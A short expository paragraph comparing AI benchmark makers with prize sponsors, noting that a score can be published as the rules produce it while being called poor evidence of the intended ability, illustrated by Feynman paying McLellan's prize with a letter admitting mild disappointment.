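The makers of an AI benchmark can be stricter than a prize sponsor, because they usually owe nobody any money. They can publish a score as the rules produce it and still say that it is poor evidence of the ability they wanted to measure. A sponsor can also pay the prize and say that the result fell short of what they hoped for, as Feynman did when he sent McLellan the cheque with a letter admitting he was slightly disappointed.
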